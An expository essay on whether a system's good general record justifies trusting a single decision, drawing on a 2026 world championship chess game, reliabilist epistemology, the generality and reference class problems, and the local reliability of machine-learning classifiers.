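# Whether a system's general reliability justifies a particular decision it makes

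## The argument from a good record to a single good decision

An argument from reliability infers that a decision is good because the person or system that made it has a good general record. Patients use it when they accept a diagnosis because the doctor is usually right, and investors use it when they follow a fund manager with a long run of good years. The argument is attractive because it requires no expertise in the subject. Someone who cannot read an X-ray can still find out how often the radiologist reads X-rays correctly. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have argued about when the inference holds. Chess is a convenient first example because computer programs now play far better than any human and analysts can sometimes establish whether a single move was right.

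On 6 December 2026 Gukesh Dommaraju, the defending world champion, played White against Javokhir Sindarov in the tenth game of their title match. At move 25 he had a chance for what Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) describes as his largest advantage of the match. He advanced his f-pawn (25.f4), the advantage disappeared, and the game ended in a draw. Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship* gives the first choice of the engine, a program that chooses moves, as 25.a4, a quiet push of the pawn on the left edge of the board. Asianet Newsable's *Gukesh misses critical win in Game 10 of World Chess Championship* (2026) calls 25.a4 the only way to keep an advantage, and a hard move for any human to find.

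Many people following the game could have defended 25.a4 only by saying that the engine chose it. The Insider's *Гукеш упустил шанс на победу и бил себя кулаком по голове*, a report in Russian, gives a chess reason for the move: after exchanges in the centre, the pawn could become passed, meaning that no enemy pawn could stop it on its way to becoming a queen. A spectator who says only that the engine chose the move is relying on the engine's record and may not know the chess reason.

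### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The system succeeds at the task at a high rate.
2. The present case is of the kind over which people measured that rate.
3. Nothing else that one knows about this case or this decision changes the odds.
4. One may act on a decision that is probably good.

Premises 1 to 3 support the interim conclusion that this decision is probably good. Premise 4 then leads to the final conclusion that one may act on it.

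Premise 1 looks very secure for chess engines. In *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, Jacobs puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the highest that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, ever reached. With that lead, the engine should score about 99 points in 100 games. This figure is rough because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents, and Stockfish's FAQ warns against comparing such ratings, but nobody doubts that the engine is stronger.

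Premise 2 requires that the position at move 25 resemble the positions in which the engine earned its record. Premise 3 would fail if, for example, the spectator learned that the engine had run for only a second, or that another strong engine rejected 25.a4. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), a blog post on what makes one move better than another, notes that engines sometimes disagree substantially and that a single engine's verdict can change with more computing time. Premise 4 depends on the stakes, since a 90% chance of being right is plenty for a move in a friendly game but may be far too low for an operation.

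### Three things the argument may show

People may use the argument to show that the decision was good, that the system had good grounds for it, or that an onlooker is justified in relying on it. An argument that supports one of these conclusions may not support the others.

In the sixth game of his 2014 title match against Viswanathan Anand, Carlsen had the better position but blundered by moving his king to d2 after about a minute's thought. ChessBase's *Chess blindness of the Champions* explains that Anand could have captured a pawn with 26...Nxe5, and after White took a rook in return, the knight would have escaped with check, won a second pawn and left Black winning. A casual spectator who knew only that the world champion had made the move would still have been justified in assuming that it was sound. Conversely, a beginner who picks 25.a4 by drawing lots makes a good move, but has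 no grounds for it and gives nobody a reason to rely on the next one.

It is harder to say whether a chess engine has grounds for its choices at all. Stockfish searches through its own moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those, scores each resulting position, and picks the move with the best score against the opponent's best reply. It discards more than 90% of the possible moves along the way. One could call the surviving variations its grounds for a choice. Under reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, justification would depend less on those variations and more on how well the process works.

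Gukesh, the world champion, said after the game that he had considered 25.a4 but could not find a continuation after the reply g6. An onlooker with an engine on a phone had a better reason than he did to believe the move was good, despite understanding far less of the position.

### What makes a decision good

A decision can be good in at least three senses: by its outcome, by its expected value when it was made (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probability on the information then available), or by comparison with the alternatives. Carlsen's king move was good by outcome, because Anand missed the reply and Carlsen won the game. Its expected value was poor, because a single capture could have undone Carlsen's comfortable position. It was also worse than the alternatives. *Magnus Carlsen Wins Dramatic Game 6 In Sochi World Championship* (2014) reports that Carlsen said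 afterwards he would rather have gone to d1, on the way to the same position, and that Kd2 was almost the only move that spoiled everything.

A high rate of success supports the claim that a move is good enough more directly than the comparative claim that it is better than the one you wanted to play. In a position where every sensible move wins, the engine's choice is good, but so is any other sensible move. In a lost position, its choice may be the best available and still lose. The claim about 25.a4 was a strong comparative one, that it alone kept the advantage.

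Chess adds another distinction, between a move's value under perfect play and its chances against a real opponent. The rules fix the value under perfect play, since every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, define an error as a move that worsens this result for the player who makes it. For positions with six pieces or fewer, they could look up the result in a tablebase, a complete table built by working backwards from finished games. For most other positions the calculation is too large to carry out, so commentators who called 25.a4 winning were reporting an engine's estimate.

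A Stockfish evaluation of +1.0 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine. The developers fitted this scale to games the program played against itself. Against a weaker opponent, the chance of winning can be much higher, and a player may win even from a position with a negative evaluation.

Strong players exploit this difference. Anderson and colleagues note that if two moves both lead to a draw under perfect play but one sets the opponent far harder problems, choosing the other could count as a kind of blunder, although their own definition ignores this. Jacobs describes young grandmasters who choose lines that engines rank second-best, because opponents will find them unfamiliar. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu played a move that engines had long marked as inferior, took his opponent out of memorised preparation and won. apriiori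 argues that even a theoretically losing move can be a better practical choice than a theoretically winning one, for instance when the win requires a queen sacrifice followed by a long sequence that the player will probably get wrong. apriiori admits to guessing how often this happens, because outside the endgame nobody can check which moves are theoretically winning or losing.

That example is relevant to 25.a4 too. The engine's estimate assumes that the engine, or something equally strong, will also play the moves that follow. Gukesh would have had to find those moves himself, with the clock running, so a move that is excellent for the engine could be less useful to him. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) makes a related point about openings, where players memorise moves from a prepared file but must also understand why those moves are supposed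 to be good.

### Predicting the result without the steps

People can often be confident that a skilled agent will succeed without being able to predict what it will do. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move can only look for the best move he can find, and would make the same guess whichever of the two was moving. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict any particular move, but it does help him predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

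The essay's other example is a lift to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict whether the driver will turn left or right at any given junction, but is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. The passenger needs to know only that the driver wants to reach the airport, plans competently and knows the city. Most predictions, by contrast, also cover the intermediate steps. If a coin lies heads up and someone turns it over every minute, the same rule gives the side facing up after seven minutes and after a hundred.

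This is a sound explanation of why it can be reasonable to trust a result in advance. It is not enough for the argument from reliability, which concludes that a turn the driver has already taken was right. Expecting to arrive supports that conclusion to some extent, since a driver who usually turned the wrong way would seldom arrive. But it justifies less confidence in the turn than in the arrival, because drivers can miss a turning, go round the block and still arrive in time for the flight.

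### From games won to moves played

A player who has a 1% chance of a serious error on each move, independently of the other moves, has about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of getting through a 40-move game without one. The player therefore makes at least one serious error in about a third of such games. To have a 99% chance of a game without serious errors, the player would need to make only about one in 4,000 moves.

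A 99% winning record shows that errors prevented a win in at most one game in a hundred. It doesn't show that serious errors are that rare, because opponents may overlook them or the player may later repair them. Suppose a player makes a serious error on 1% of moves and opponents punish only one in ten of these errors. The player then has a 0.1% chance per move of making an error that is punished, and gets through 40 moves unpunished 96% of the time (0.999^40), even though a third of the games contain a serious error.

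Gukesh's match contains both kinds of case. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) reports that the first major mistake came in the fifth game, when Gukesh offered a queen trade that led to a losing endgame, and he lost. In the tenth game, Lichess faults Sindarov's sixteenth move for allowing a powerful sacrifice. It also says Gukesh was perhaps too hasty on move 19 and missed the best move on move 25. Sindarov later had a slight advantage and failed to use it. The game was drawn, and someone who saw only the score could not tell it from a quiet draw.

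The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. Researchers who study AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks step by step, use the same formula. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. It treats this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, treats independent errors as a useful null model that has not been confirmed empirically, and describes runs that tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong. Something similar happens to human players. Anand saw the missed capture as soon as he had moved, never settled down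 again and lost quickly. If errors cluster in this way, then for a given average error rate, more games will be free of errors than the formula predicts, and the remaining games will be worse.

### What a rating summarises

People usually state a chess player's record as an Elo rating, a number calculated from results. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. For a 400-point gap, that is about 0.91 points per game.

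*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a short story, explains what a chess rating stands for. Mr. Humman, a club player, protests that no single number can sum up his play, since one player is better at forks and another at skewers (two standard tactics). Tessa, who is arguing with him, agrees that there is no number inside a player's head. She asks him to imagine, for every possible position, how likely he is to make each legal move, and then to compare his probable moves with those of a stronger player, Mr. Neumann. In each position, an arrow shows whose move would probably be better and by how much. About 90% of the arrows point towards Neumann, and the rating gap summarises them all, giving most weight to the positions that arise when the two men play.

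On this picture, Humman is wrong to deny that Neumann is the better player. Yet Humman's move would probably be the better one in one position out of ten, and the rating does not identify those positions. The 90% figure comes from a story, but Anderson and colleagues found real positions of this sort. They used millions of recorded decisions in simple endgames to compare players of different strength in the same position. Stronger players often erred less, as one would expect in most cases. But in some common positions skill made no difference, and in several the stronger players erred more often.

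They also found that whether a player made an error depended more on the position than on the player. They measured a position's danger by the share of legal moves that are errors. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, made errors more often in positions where 90% of the moves were errors than players rated 1200 did in positions where only 30% were. A player's average error rate therefore combines errors from very safe positions with errors from very dangerous ones.

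apriiori, replying to the story, objects that the arrows leave out part of what a rating measures. Good players steer the game towards positions that suit them and away from those that suit the opponent, and a score for each move taken alone misses this. So a rating can reflect real skill that move-by-move marks would not show. There are technical doubts as well. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, point out that the system assumes that differences in strength add up along a single line, and prove that it can misrepresent even some simple games in which the players do have a consistent order. Among engines the summary becomes very coarse. Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that produces only a small rating gap. Those hundred games would contain thousands of moves, and only 21 of the games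 had a winner.

### The premise most open to doubt

For engines, premise 1 is usually about games, while the conclusion is about a single move. A defender can repair this by measuring moves directly, with tablebases where they exist and longer analysis elsewhere. Premise 2 is harder to repair and is probably the most doubtful of the four. The position before 25.a4 can be grouped with middlegames, with positions where the kings have castled on opposite sides, or with positions where the engine's first choice is a pawn move that a world champion considered and rejected. The engine may have a different success rate in each group, and its overall record does not determine which group to use.

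Defenders of the argument can reply that a modern chess engine is so strong that its success rate is high for every class of moves, so the choice of class hardly matters. Critics can answer that people seldom say "the engine chose it" about an obvious recapture. They say it about moves that puzzle them, so the relevant rate is the one for puzzling moves. Match results cannot settle this disagreement because nobody recorded which moves were puzzling.

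## Reliable processes and justified beliefs

The argument from reliability gets its strongest philosophical support from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it has a high success rate. Under this theory, someone who defends 25.a4 by citing the engine's record is citing the right kind of fact. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, finds perhaps the earliest explicit version of reliabilism in a paper by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, published in 1931. Ramsey proposed that a belief amounts to knowledge if it is true, certain and reliably formed. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, turned the idea into a theory of justification, and most of the later debate starts from his version.

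### How one belief inherits a success rate

Goldman wanted to explain justified belief without using terms such as "good grounds", which need explaining as much as "justified" does. He first considered theories in which justification depends only on what someone believes, not on how the belief came about. As a counterexample to one of them, he imagined Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of hopelessly muddled reasoning. Nelson's belief is unjustified even though it could not possibly be false.

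Goldman concluded that the cause of a belief matters to whether it is justified, and asked what the good causes have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. More reliable processes also produce better justified beliefs. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards has a better justified belief about it than someone who glimpses it from far away, and people make fewer mistakes about things they see close up.

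A single event has no success rate because it produces only one belief, so Goldman assigns reliability to types of process, which can produce true beliefs, for example, 80% of the time. A belief is justified if the events that caused it are an instance of a type with a high enough success rate, even if the belief turns out to be false. Goldman sets no exact threshold because he thinks the everyday idea of justification is vague on this point, but he is clear that the threshold is below 100%.

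Beliefs formed by reasoning must meet an extra condition to be justified, because even faultless reasoning can lead from false beliefs to false conclusions. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if its results are mostly true when its inputs are true. A belief produced by such a process is justified only if the input beliefs were justified too. Similarly, if the operator of a chess engine has put a pawn on the wrong square, the engine may analyse that position perfectly and recommend a move that is a blunder in the real one.

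The spectator sees the engine's choice on a phone and comes to believe that 25.a4 is the best move. That belief is justified if believing what the engine displays leads to the truth in a high proportion of cases. The first three premises closely match this account. Premise 1 gives the success rate, premise 2 places the belief among the cases that the rate covers, and premise 3 allows for contrary evidence, which reliabilists need a separate clause to handle. Premise 4 concerns action, which the theory does not cover.

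Goldman hesitated over whether the belief-forming process includes events outside the believer, but decided to count only events in the nervous system. On this view, the spectator's process begins at the screen. The engine is part of the surroundings, though its quality still affects how often the resulting beliefs are true. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) treats a computer system's output as testimony and includes the system's own calculation in the process. Others have extended reliabilism to software and call this computational reliabilism.

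### A clairvoyant who never checked

Laurence BonJour's 1980 counterexample, which Beddor sets out, concerns Norman, a highly reliable clairvoyant. The spectator has presumably heard that engines are strong, but Norman has never tested his power and has no evidence for or against it. One day he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. On the simplest version of reliabilism, his belief is justified.

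BonJour thinks that Norman's belief about the president's location is unjustified. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason for that belief, so it cannot support his belief about the president. If he does not believe that he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to give up the hunch. Keith Lehrer gives a similar example. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Truetemp that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, and Truetemp finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside.

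Some reliabilists reply by adding a condition on where the process came from. Jack Lyons requires a belief that is not inferred from other beliefs to come from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints. He contrasts Norman with Nyrmoon, an alien whose whole species evolved clairvoyance and who has never reflected on it. Nyrmoon's belief seems justified. Beddor answers with Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without the faculty and gained an even better one an hour later from radioactive waste. He sees no reason to think less of her beliefs because of the accident. John Greco instead requires the faculty to be stable and well integrated with the rest of the person's thinking, but a Norman who had hunches every day, all consistent with what he sees and hears, would seem to meet that condition.

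Goldman's 1986 reply bears most directly on the argument from reliability. He argued that Norman does have contrary evidence. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that he kept forming inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. He hasn't, which is a reason to think that he has no such power. Beddor tests this explanation by imagining Norman as a baby who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby is too young for the lack of a track record to be evidence against clairvoyance. Beddor is inclined to call this belief justified, though he accepts that others may be uneasy about it. If he is right, premise 3 fails in the adult Norman's case, and the case does not show that every believer needs evidence for premise 1.

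This reply requires an account of contrary evidence, and reliabilists have had trouble giving one. Beddor's *Reasons for Reliabilism* describes Lori, who sees a wall that looks red. Sal, who is usually right, tells her that hidden red lights are shining on it. Her eyesight is as good as before, but she is no longer justified in believing that the wall is red. Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief loses its justification if the believer could also have used another reliable process that would have made her drop it. Lori had such a process available, since she could have believed Sal.

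But if another reliable acquaintance tells Lori, convincingly but wrongly, that Sal is a compulsive liar, Lori can apparently trust her eyes again. Yet on Goldman's proposal her belief remains unjustified, because believing Sal is still a reliable process available to her. A spectator could be in the same situation if a second engine rejected 25.a4 and someone credible then mistakenly reported that this engine had been analysing a different game. To judge premise 3, we therefore need to ask both whether a reliable source disagrees and what the spectator has learned about that source.

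### Whether an onlooker needs evidence

Goldman thinks that, in general, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People forget where they learned much of what they know and may be unable to justify it when asked, but he does not conclude that their beliefs are unjustified. On this view, a child who believes whatever a good chess engine displays could have justified beliefs about chess moves.

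However, when someone argues from the engine's reliability that 25.a4 is probably good, the conclusion rests on the belief that the engine has a high success rate. By Goldman's condition on reasoning, the conclusion is justified only if that belief is. A spectator who only guesses that the app is strong does not meet this condition, even if the guess is correct. The spectator doesn't need to collect the statistics personally, since reading a competent report is also a reliable process, but does need some support for premise 1. So does anyone who wants to persuade others, because a listener who doubts the move has no reason to accept an unsupported claim about the engine.

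Philosophers are more divided about the opposite case, in which the evidence is excellent and the system is bad. In the standard example, a demon deceives Renée with illusions of an ordinary life. Her senses constantly mislead her, but many people feel she is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her. Some reliabilists answer that she is unjustified but blameless. Others judge her senses by how they perform in normal conditions, or in the world of whoever is assessing her. A spectator who has read honest reports about an engine but is using a tampered copy is in a milder version of Renée's position. Whether or not the spectator's belief is justified, it was reasonable to rely on the engine, and the move may still be bad.

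### One process, many success rates

Goldman noticed in 1979 that the success rate of the process behind a belief depends on how broadly or narrowly one describes the process. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, developed this point into one of the most serious objections to the theory.

Conee and Feldman's example is Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree nearby and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events that led to his belief happened only once, but they are an instance of forming a belief by sight, of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves and, because Smith is looking through glass, of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. Judging maples by their typical look is very reliable, but identifying trees behind solid obstructions is generally unreliable, because few obstructions are transparent.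 All these descriptions are true, and there are endlessly many others, so we can't use reliabilism to judge whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which description counts.

Suppose an engine has chosen 10,000 moves. Strong players would also have chosen 9,500 of them, and 95 of those were wrong. They would have rejected the other 500, and 100 of those were wrong. The engine's success rate is about 98% for all moves, 99% for the moves strong players would have chosen and 80% for the moves they would have rejected. A move that a world champion has rejected belongs to both the 98% class and the 80% class, so premise 2 has no definite meaning until the person using it chooses a class.

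One could keep dividing the 500 moves until each class contained a single move, with a success rate of either 0% or 100%. Feldman had already named this the Single Case Problem. With types that narrow, all true beliefs would be justified and all false ones unjustified. He called the problem with overly broad types the No-Distinction Problem. If the relevant type is just "inferring", beliefs formed by good and bad inferences are equally justified.

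Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, deals with the Single Case Problem by treating reliability as a disposition. A thermometer can be reliable on the day it leaves the factory, before anyone has used it, because its reliability depends on how often it would be right over a suitable range of cases. A type with only one actual instance therefore need not be 0% or 100% reliable. This account doesn't settle which type to use. It is also vague in a new way, because the suitable range consists of the sorts of situation that people typically encounter.

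Conee and Feldman require any solution to the generality problem to follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and remain a form of reliabilism rather than another theory under its name. They compare choosing process types case by case to explaining every horse race by saying that the winner was the suitable type of horse. Someone who already knows the result can always find a property to call suitable. People who argue about engines face the same temptation, since they can cite an engine's record over all moves when it succeeds and call the position exceptional when it fails.

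### Attempts to choose the right type

The way people ordinarily talk may help identify the relevant type of process. Most people shown a picture of a Labrador call it a dog rather than a Labrador or an animal. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson think that people also prefer a middle level of generality when they describe how someone came to believe something. Beddor reports experiments in which Jönsson showed participants clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants used the same verb. In a follow-up, one group rated how reliable the character's process was and another rated how justified the belief was. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly.

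This is some evidence that people sort processes in similar ways, but they may not sort them finely enough. Conee and Feldman point out that a hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. Most people would say that the spectator believes in 25.a4 "because the engine chose it", and would say the same about the engine's easiest recapture.

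Mark Heller leaves the choice of type to the context of the conversation. Conee and Feldman agree that this sometimes works. If the owner of an old car lists three ways of starting it, uses one and then calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process he means. But someone who says that Smith knows there is a maple outside usually hasn't mentioned a process, or even thought of one. This objection has less force against premise 2, because someone who offers the argument from reliability can state which class of cases they mean, though critics can still ask for the reason behind that choice.

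Juan Comesaña defines the relevant type by the believer's evidence, as forming a belief that p on the basis of evidence E. As *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) explains, he thinks that any account of what it takes to base a belief on evidence will also solve the generality problem. Buijsman objects that users of a computer system often have only one piece of evidence, that the system gave this output, so easy and hard cases fall under the same type. A spectator whose belief is also based on Gukesh's rejection of the move would fall under a narrower type, perhaps with a lower success rate. On Comesaña's view, the better-informed of two spectators could therefore be less justified in trusting the engine. This is less odd than it sounds, since the extra information is a reason for doubt.

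On Alston's account, a person forms a belief by applying a function, a psychological habit that leads from certain features of an experience to a belief. The function actually used determines the type of process. If Smith recognised the maple by its leaves, the reliability of her process depends on how often that way of recognising maples would give true beliefs, even though she could have recognised the tree by its bark. Alston assumes that there is a fact about which function was used, and says that reliabilists should give up if there is not.

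Conee and Feldman reply that there are too many such facts. When a pot of water boils at sea level, it is physically accurate to describe the event as water boiling at that pressure, as water boiling, or as a liquid boiling. Similarly, Smith's belief is an exercise of both a narrow ability to recognise this leaf shape and a broader ability to tell maples from oaks and elms.

Choosing the narrowest function creates another difficulty. Suppose Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones instead counts the notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six (his "tree number") and gets nine, which he takes to be the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves have that many notches, both are responding to a perfectly reliable sign, so the narrow types make Jones's belief as justified as Smith's.

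In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons draws on cognitive psychology for a more detailed scheme. Two processes belong to the same type if they follow the same algorithm, step by step, and have the same parameters. Table lookup, repeated addition and the method children learn at school are three different algorithms for multiplying two numbers. Parameters are general psychological variables that affect the processing, such as mood, attention and the number of distractions. They allow Lyons to separate drunken from sober reasoning even if both use the same algorithm.

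Lyons designed the scheme for minds, but we can try it on chess engines. Stockfish running for a second and Stockfish running for an hour would probably count as two types of process, because the time limit affects the search. Moves that puzzle a world champion and moves that seem obvious would belong to one type, because the champion's reaction has no effect on the calculation, although the engine may succeed at different rates on them. Lyons accepts that an algorithm can be very reliable for one range of inputs and unreliable for another. He treats the choice of environment as a separate problem that reliabilists must also solve.

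James Beebe's proposal uses success rates directly. He begins with all the processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in the same kind of cognitive system. He then divides this class by every factor that changes the probability of a true belief. The relevant type is the broadest class that contains the case and that no such factor can divide further. If an engine did worse on puzzling moves, Beebe's method would put those moves in a separate class, which seems to be what premise 2 requires.

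The dividing goes too far. Buijsman, following an argument by Julian Dutant and Olsson, illustrates this with Lyons's example of someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. Among positive whole numbers, this gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. Restricting the class to numbers up to a million raises the success rate, and smaller limits raise it further, until only 2 × 2 remains and adding never fails. Every lucky success then counts as the product of a perfectly reliable process. Kampa (2018), in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, thinks this refutes Beebe.

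For premise 2, the proposals therefore have opposite weaknesses. Everyday descriptions and Lyons's algorithms give classes large enough to measure a success rate, but these classes mix easy cases with hard ones. Beebe's method separates them but may leave a class too small to measure a success rate.

### The same problem for probabilities

Philosophers disagree about whether only reliabilists have this problem. Michael Bishop argues that it affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who cites the reliability of a process as a reason must explain why the reliability of that type is the relevant one. Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that the problem is specific to process reliabilism and essentially similar views. Whoever is right about theories of justification, people who use the argument from reliability do cite the reliability of a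 process as a reason, so they must explain their choice of type even if they know nothing about reliabilism.

Philosophers of probability call the corresponding difficulty the reference class problem. An insurer who asks how likely a 60-year-old customer is to die within ten years will get one figure for 60-year-olds, a higher one for 60-year-old smokers and a lower one for marathon runners of that age, and the customer may belong to all three groups. Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem arises for all the main interpretations of probability, though many see it as a problem only for those who define probabilities as frequencies. If a probability is a physical tendency, for instance, it depends on how one describes the set-up that has the tendency. If it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, it depends on which evidence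 one includes.

Some versions of these interpretations, such as the view that any degrees of belief are acceptable if they are consistent with one another, avoid the problem. Hájek replies that such views do not explain why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. Beddor illustrates the drawback with someone who starts out certain that space invaders are among us and that tin hats are the only protection. Without breaking any rule of probability, this person can remain certain despite any evidence that does not logically contradict these beliefs.

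Hájek suggests treating conditional probability as basic. The probability that a move is good given that the engine chose it differs from the probability given that the engine chose it and a world champion rejected it. Both can be correct, and there is no further question about which is the real probability of the move being good. The solutions to the generality problem then look like different proposals about what to put after the word "given": the ordinary description of the process, the believer's evidence, the algorithm, or every factor that makes a difference.

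Hájek accepts that this leaves a practical problem, because a person who has to act must still choose a probability to act on. The obvious advice to the spectator is to consider everything relevant they know, including what Gukesh did. But nobody may have measured the engine's success rate for such a specific class, and even a well-measured rate would not guarantee that this move is good.

### Measuring reliability close to the case

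Buijsman accepts a broad type of process, such as believing what a certain system outputs, and asks which inputs to use when measuring its reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes a method's global reliability, across all or many of its uses, from its local reliability in situations linked to the one in question. Buijsman argues that justification depends on a form of local reliability.

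His main example is a program that names the objects in a picture that the user cannot see. Developers test such programs on images set aside for the purpose, and good programs score above 90%. But virtually every such program would do badly over all possible inputs, because many of these are meaningless static and the programs typically cannot answer "I don't know". Even small changes to a sensible picture can cause errors, and in one case they led a program to label a yellow bus an ostrich.

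Programs can also fail on realistic pictures. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier on pictures of vehicles. It recognised them perfectly in typical positions, but when the vehicles were rotated, it labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned fire truck as a bobsled. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses. The result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that two correct measurements of one program's accuracy can differ widely when the test pictures differ. Suppose a program correctly classifies 99% of ordinary photographs and 3% of randomly posed vehicles. Its overall accuracy is about 98% if one picture in a hundred shows a random pose, and 51% if half of them do.

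The inputs can also change after testing. Programs that had predicted consumer demand well became very inaccurate when the covid-19 pandemic began and people started buying far more face masks and hand gel. Sudden purchases of garden equipment, which fraud detectors had flagged, stopped being a good sign of fraud.

Buijsman argues that justification cannot require reliability over all possible inputs, because people can get justified beliefs from systems like these even though the systems are unreliable over that full range. A sceptic could agree that the systems are unreliable and conclude instead that the users' beliefs are unjustified. Buijsman points out that similar image-recognition systems help cars drive themselves fairly well on highways, and that programs often outperform people at narrow tasks. These are good reasons to rely on the systems in those settings, but they will mainly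 persuade someone who already thinks that success there is enough for justification.

Buijsman proposes to measure reliability over cases in which both the input and the content of the belief are similar to those in the actual case. A 2018 study of programs that classify faces by gender shows why the input matters. Accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group with the worst results. On Buijsman's proposal, a user who believes the program about a white man's face has a justified belief, but may not have one about a Black woman's face, despite doing the same thing both times. Content matters because a program may be good at recognising hammers and bad at recognising screens. To judge a report of a hammer, one should count both the pictures in which the program reports a hammer and those in which it misses one.

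Buijsman adds that the range must be reasonably large and must not be chosen by looking at where the system succeeds. This rules out the person who multiplies by adding and happens to be right about 2 × 2. The system also must not succeed within the range by accident. Buijsman discusses Fortuna, who saw her first barn yesterday and now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She happens to be in an area full of fake barns, where every yellow building is a real barn and no other building is. Her method works there by luck, whereas an image classifier works on familiar kinds of photographs because its developers trained it on them. Buijsman leaves a full account of this difference to future work.

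He also leaves open much of what "similar" means. One measure that he cites compares two inputs feature by feature and divides each difference by the amount that the feature usually varies:

dist(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ and x′ₖ are the values of feature k in the two inputs, and MADₖ is the median distance of that feature's values from their own median. Suppose the MAD in a set of loan applications is 10 years for age and $20,000 for income. Two applicants who are 5 years and $4,000 apart then have a distance of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The formula does not determine which features to include, or how small the distance must be for two inputs to count as similar.

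With pictures, the choice of features makes a large difference. Compared by pixels, a photograph with one altered pixel is almost identical to the original, yet that change can make a classifier fail. A bus lying on its side has very different pixels from the same bus on its wheels, although people easily recognise both. Buijsman would allow only plausible changes, so a face could have a different nose but not a third eye.

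Buijsman applies the same rule to young birds that recognise their parents by a red spot on the beak. He says the range of cases used to judge their reliability should include different lighting and slightly different beaks, but not spots of another colour, because the birds rely on the red and a green spot is implausible. Appealing to what the birds rely on is risky, because if evaluators may hold fixed whatever a process depends on, they can exclude the cases in which it would fail. This conflicts with Buijsman's rule against choosing the range by the results it gives.

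Similarity is hard to define for chess positions too. Moving one pawn by one square hardly changes the board but can turn a win into a loss, so two positions that look alike may differ greatly in difficulty. Anderson and colleagues measured the danger of simple endgame positions by the share of legal moves that are errors, and this measure might group positions better. But we would already have to know which moves were right to calculate it for the position before 25.a4.

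## What an average success rate guarantees about one case

Suppose a system is right in 98% of ordinary cases, which make up nine tenths of the total, and in 68% of the unusual remaining tenth. Its overall success rate is 95% (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%). Someone who knows only that a case comes from the whole collection should put the chance that the system is right at 95%. But if they can see that the case is unusual, they should use 68%, which raises the chance of error from 5% to 32%.

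A system's overall error rate sets some limit on its error rate within any one group. If the system errs in a share α of all cases, and a group makes up a share δ of them, its error rate within the group is at most α/δ. With 5% errors overall, the error rate in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases can't exceed 50%. In a group that makes up a twentieth or less, the system could be wrong every time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's statements could be right 95% of the time overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

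This matters for premise 2 because the moves people argue about are rare. If a world champion rejects the engine's choice in one position in 200, the engine could be wrong in all of those positions and still have a 99.5% success rate. Nobody believes that engines do that badly in those positions, but the evidence that they do better has to come from something other than the average.

### Calibration and individual risk

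Many systems attach a probability to each answer, which seems to address the individual case directly. The usual test of such probabilities is calibration: of the cases given probability p, a share p should turn out true. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | π(X) = p) = p

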